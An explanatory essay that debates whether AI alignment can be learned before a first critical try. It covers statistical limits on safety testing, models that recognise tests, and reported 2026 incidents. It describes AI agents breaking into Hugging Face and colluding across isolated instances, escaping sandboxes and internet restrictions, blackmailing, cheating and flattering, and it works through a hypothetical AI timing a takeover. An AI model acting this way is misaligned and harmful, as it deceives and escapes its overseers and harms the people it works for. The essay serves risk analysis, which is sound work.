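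A trial with little at stake is weak evidence of how someone would behave with real power. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this on their book's website, in a passage that a commenter quoted under *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, a post by the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak. If you made a colleague, Bob, pretend dictator of your town before giving him the country, he might behave well only because the townspeople could still beat him up. Developers might fool an AI into believing that it had real power, but they would then need a good theory of how it thinks, both to know that the trick had worked and to predict how a smarter successor would differ.

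### What developers can learn beforehand

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts much of this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he writes that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking control from humanity, and he agrees that the first critical try must succeed. But he rejects the claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then, and he says Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims. Yudkowsky says he doesn't hold the second claim, so they disagree about how useful those earlier lessons are.

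Christiano thinks researchers can learn a lot by studying small models of alignment failure. They can also measure their progress in understanding a network's inner workings, because they have standards they can't yet meet. He thinks having no second chance hurts institutions more than it hurts the science. When a bridge falls down, its builders have to find out why. But AI companies can probably sell valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time.

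He also answers item 13. He argues that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they lose regardless of any other problems. If they succeed, they can study the other problems in an AI that no longer hides them. This argument is persuasive for problems that deception conceals, but less so for problems that appear late because they require more ability, since a less capable AI would not yet have them to reveal, even if it were honest.

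Deception may also be easy to catch at first. *Irretrievability* quotes the researcher Sam Marks, who expects that some AIs will try to deceive people before they are good at it. Christiano argues that developers constantly train models to do impressive things, which works against any model that hides its abilities. He expects developers to see an AI that can do something slightly less impressive than developing molecular nanotechnology before anyone has one that can do that.

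He argues that developers can keep training an AI as it gradually improves, so they don't have to carry good behaviour across one drastic leap in intelligence. He compares this to breeding people for friendliness and readiness to accept correction. He thinks that if the smartest of the friendly people kept running the programme carefully, it would plausibly break down only once people had become far more capable than humans are today.

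Defenders of Yudkowsky's view reply that the earlier lessons would still have to carry over. One of them wrote under Barak's post that people can learn from their failures on one side of the gap, but on the other "failure kills the observer". On this view, even a smooth transition requires methods that work on both sides. Another commenter answered that conditions can differ in ways that don't affect whether a machine works, since one built in America usually works in Australia.

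A third commenter argued that an AI able to win has a reason to betray its developers, while a weaker one mostly doesn't. That difference should matter, and it is much more specific than a general warning about new conditions. But it still depends on what the AI wants, because a system has no reason to seize power if doing so wouldn't serve its aims. The possibility of a final failure therefore makes it more harmful to be wrong about whether an AI's good behaviour will continue in new conditions, but doesn't make that mistake more likely.

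### Whether gradual progress removes the critical moment

Barak thinks Yudkowsky and Soares draw too sharp a line between present AI and superintelligence. His version of the story has many Bobs, including one that does an intern's work, a later one that manages a team, and another that might run a town and then a province. If they all meant harm, each would have to hide it perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. He expects to see failures that grow in size, and he thinks that if people lose, it will be because they had many chances and missed them all.

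Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the same case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* using the example of Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, where people can observe and correct problems. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, told Transformer in *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models.

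Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page on their book's website, that their best guess is that machine intelligence has thresholds where ability jumps suddenly, but that their argument would hold without them. In their book's main story, the AI that causes the catastrophe is not far beyond human ability.

A smooth rise in ability can also produce a sudden change in behaviour. One commenter on Barak's post imagines an AI whose chance of successfully taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and which will try once it estimates that chance at 23 per cent. It behaves perfectly for 22 days and makes its attempt on the 23rd. A cautious company might trick it into overestimating its chances by five points. The AI would then act on day 18, and the company would probably stop it and learn from the attempt, but would face an 18 per cent risk of final failure.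 If the company could add 20 points, the AI would act on day 3 and the risk would be 3 per cent, though the trick would have to be much more convincing.

Barak objected that the example has only one AI, and that this AI cares about nothing except taking over. With many copies in use, some would misjudge when to act. If each of 1,000 copies independently had a 1 per cent chance of giving itself away, the chance that none would is about one in 23,000. But copies of the same model tend to reason alike, so they might all wait.

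Another commenter described a harder case. Suppose AIs can reliably hide their aims from level 6 upwards and can win from level 9. Developers can catch and study only AIs below level 6, which, unlike the rest, are bad at hiding their aims. The methods developed on these AIs must work on everything up to level 9. Barak agreed that this is among the hardest things to study, but he still expects to learn from current and future models, even if he learns that the problem is getting worse.

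Gradual progress also means taking the risk more than once. If each new generation of AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing a final catastrophe, the chance of getting through ten generations is 60 per cent. If developers learn enough each time to halve the risk, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. If the risk doubles each time, the chance of getting through even five generations is about 8 per cent. The outcome depends on whether safety improves faster than the danger grows, which gradual progress alone doesn't guarantee.

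Carlsmith places the critical try at the first point, if there is one, when AIs have a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower everyone if they try. People could try to prevent any AI, or any group of AIs that might cooperate, from ever having that much power, but this would become harder as AIs ran more of the economy. Barak himself accepts that AIs could perhaps cause extinction if people depended on them deeply enough and they all turned malicious at the same moment.

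### Three thousand tests without a failure

Suppose developers put an AI through 3,000 tests and it behaves well in all of them. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − *p*)^3000. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.1 per cent:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1 per cent

The developers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent, if the tests are a fair sample of the situations the AI will meet. If 1 per cent of real situations are of a kind they didn't test, the AI might fail in all of them. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 0.99 × 0.1 + 1, or about 1.1 per cent.

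| Share of real situations of an untested kind | Limit after 3,000 clean tests | Limit after 3 million clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 10.0% |

Running a thousand times as many tests of the same kind hardly improves the second and third rows. Developers would do better to find out what their tests have left out. They can't include the situation in item 14, because a test that gives an AI a real chance of winning is no longer safe. The true failure rate in that situation could be zero, but the tests don't establish that.

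Even the first row is not very reassuring if a single failure is fatal, because small risks add up over many situations. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of any failure in a million situations is below 1 per cent, developers would need about 300 million tests without a failure. But few real failures would be fatal, and other safeguards might catch them.

The developers must also account for the versions they rejected. An AI with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 tests by luck. If they test up to 20 equally flawed versions and release the first that passes every test, they have a 64 per cent chance of releasing one. Each new version may be an improvement, but the test results alone can't show that. They would need to run new tests on the version they chose.

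### Models that recognise tests

The calculation assumes that the AI behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. If it can recognise 90 per cent of the tests and always behaves well in those, only 300 of the 3,000 show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, and the limit rises from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent. The developers may not know which 300 those are, and the most realistic tests may also be the most ordinary, giving the AI little opportunity to do harm.

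OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AIs for deception, studied this kind of hidden misconduct together in 2025. In the discussion of Barak's post, a contributor to that work warned that as models better understand their situation, the misbehaviour researchers observe will by default fall to zero, which will look like progress. Companies will also want to train directly against the misconduct they see, which may leave its cause in place. Yudkowsky similarly argues in item 27 of *AGI Ruin* that training against a detector of bad thoughts rewards both better thoughts and bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

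OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its programming agent. Astra was flagged for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Tasks from real work should be harder to recognise as tests than invented ones, but OpenAI still says that awareness of testing limits what it can learn from its alignment results. If Astra had drawn no flags, the test would have put its failure rate below about one in 18,000, but it did draw some. If each new model halved the rate, a thousandfold reduction would take ten models.

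### The charge that nobody can test the theory

If good conduct in tests is weak evidence of safety, it is hard to see what observation could count against Yudkowsky's view. Barnett and colleagues founded Mechanize, which builds practice tasks for AI. They call the arguments Yudkowsky makes with Soares fundamentally untestable. They accept that nobody can produce an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence, but they think a theory about present training methods should also yield predictions about present models.

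Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks and flattered users. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are rare and very human faults, which don't suggest alien motives. They add that models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, observed problems and corrected them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendly words are little evidence about its motives, since its developers trained it to produce them. Barnett and colleagues think this is as unreasonable as suspecting a colleague who brings in home-made biscuits of trying to poison the office.

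The comparison leaves out why we trust the colleague. People have shared food for thousands of years, and we know poisoners are extremely rare. We have no such record for AIs that could gain by harming us. If a friendly AI and a patient hostile one would both be polite today, politeness should barely change our opinion. This also means that evidence from present models can't justify Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster.

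One reader of the essay replied that a sound argument can justify concern before anyone observes the danger. If a person can describe a strategy for deceiving trainers that current models can't carry out, a more capable model might use it. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* says that arguments for a high risk are unfalsifiable and lack evidence but may still be right, and that much depends on how heavily a person weighs theory against observation. It predicts that repeated testing and improvement will solve alignment, but nobody can test that forecast on a superintelligence beforehand either.

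The two sides do disagree about what to expect before superintelligence arrives. Barak asked what results from current AI would change his opponents' expectations. One commenter named two, both of which researchers can check. Developers could show near-zero rates of bad behaviour on tasks within a model's ability, with no lies in its reasoning and no deleted projects, or they could fully explain the inner workings of the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The commenter said that success would make the optimists' case more plausible but probably wouldn't settle the matter. Another warned that a determined effort to drive the rates to zero could merely hide the problem.

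Christiano offered in 2022 to make competing predictions on any question that Yudkowsky thought would favour his view. Some existing claims are specific enough to compare with events. Barak and Christiano expect visible failures before the fatal one, which is compatible with Yudkowsky's expectation in item 12 that problems will return after a first patch as intelligence rises.

### The incidents of 2026

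In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It seems they were mainly trying to work out how the test would score them. The attack began on 11 July. According to its incident report, OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

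Anthropic and Meta also reported that models had got out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

In August, OpenAI then delayed Astra because of the model's hacking ability, perhaps the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It also paused part of its training for two weeks and put a major training run on hold (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*). OpenAI now requires monitoring designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity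 if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past its internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models use software tools. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests.

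These events fit Barak's forecast well. The failures were visible and fell far short of catastrophe, and OpenAI changed its methods because of them. OpenAI also caught the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use the model. The agents' apparent motive in July resembles that of ordinary cheating on tests, which Barnett and colleagues had called one of the most plausible risks. There is no sign that the agents were plotting to kill anyone.

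But the events also fit item 12. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope, then had to shelve the next version for failing to do so. Agents got past restrictions in July and again in September, after the company had strengthened its controls. A delay of nine days would matter a great deal with an AI that could do lasting damage. Even in an hour, an agent that acts once a second can take 3,600 actions. People learned only about the agents they caught, so we can't tell from these incidents how many others misbehaved unnoticed.

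The companies' response supports Christiano's worry about institutions. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both taking precautions, "but neither is stopping". Visible failures did lead to pauses, but most were short, and the companies themselves decided when they had learned enough to continue.

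### If powerful technology needs many trials

According to Item 11, developers must choose between an AI too weak to help and one whose good behaviour must extend as far as its abilities. They are limited to these two options only if nobody can practise with the powerful technology itself. If a molecular machine needs a few hundred laboratory trials, developers could watch the AI as it learns the domain and correct its behaviour there.

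Christiano thinks the first AIs to carry out great technological projects will train on small tasks with quick feedback and combine those skills in large collaborations, which will include many people at first. He says Yudkowsky's item 11 doesn't address that kind of system. He also thinks that checking a design is usually much easier than producing it, so people could inspect the AI's proposals at each stage. Yudkowsky disagrees, arguing in item 30 that if people can foresee all the effects of a plan, the AI that made it is too weak for a pivotal act.

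Repeated trials would expose some kinds of misalignment much better than others. Suppose an AI needs 200 trials to build a machine, and that it is misaligned and careless enough to do something visibly wrong in 2 per cent of them. Its developers would have a 98 per cent chance of seeing at least one warning, compared with 2 per cent if the machine worked on the first trial. A misaligned AI that slipped up only once in 10,000 trials would have a 98 per cent chance of getting through all 200 unnoticed. Either AI would also learn from the trials how to build the machine.

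Yudkowsky would add that a careful project may lose to a careless one. In item 4, he estimates that five other groups will be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. But if the danger depends on slow physical experiments, those groups must do them too, so everyone faces the same delay unless the results leak. Christiano also denies that the leader must gain time with a single pivotal act. He thinks well-behaved AIs could lower the risk gradually by helping with alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and taking up opportunities a misaligned AI would otherwise use to grow.

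The larger weakness in this reassuring picture is that the danger may come before nanotechnology. An AI can practise breaking into computers millions of times in simulated networks, at little cost and without hurting anyone, so its hacking ability doesn't have to extend far beyond its training. Hacking is also where the agents misbehaved in 2026. One of Yudkowsky's examples of a critical try in item 3 is an AI that builds something smarter than itself on hacked machines, which requires no laboratory.

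Slow physical trials would still limit what such an AI could do next. It would need people until it could build and repair machines itself, and they might have months or years to find it and shut it down. They could use that time only if they had kept a way to run power stations and hospitals without it.
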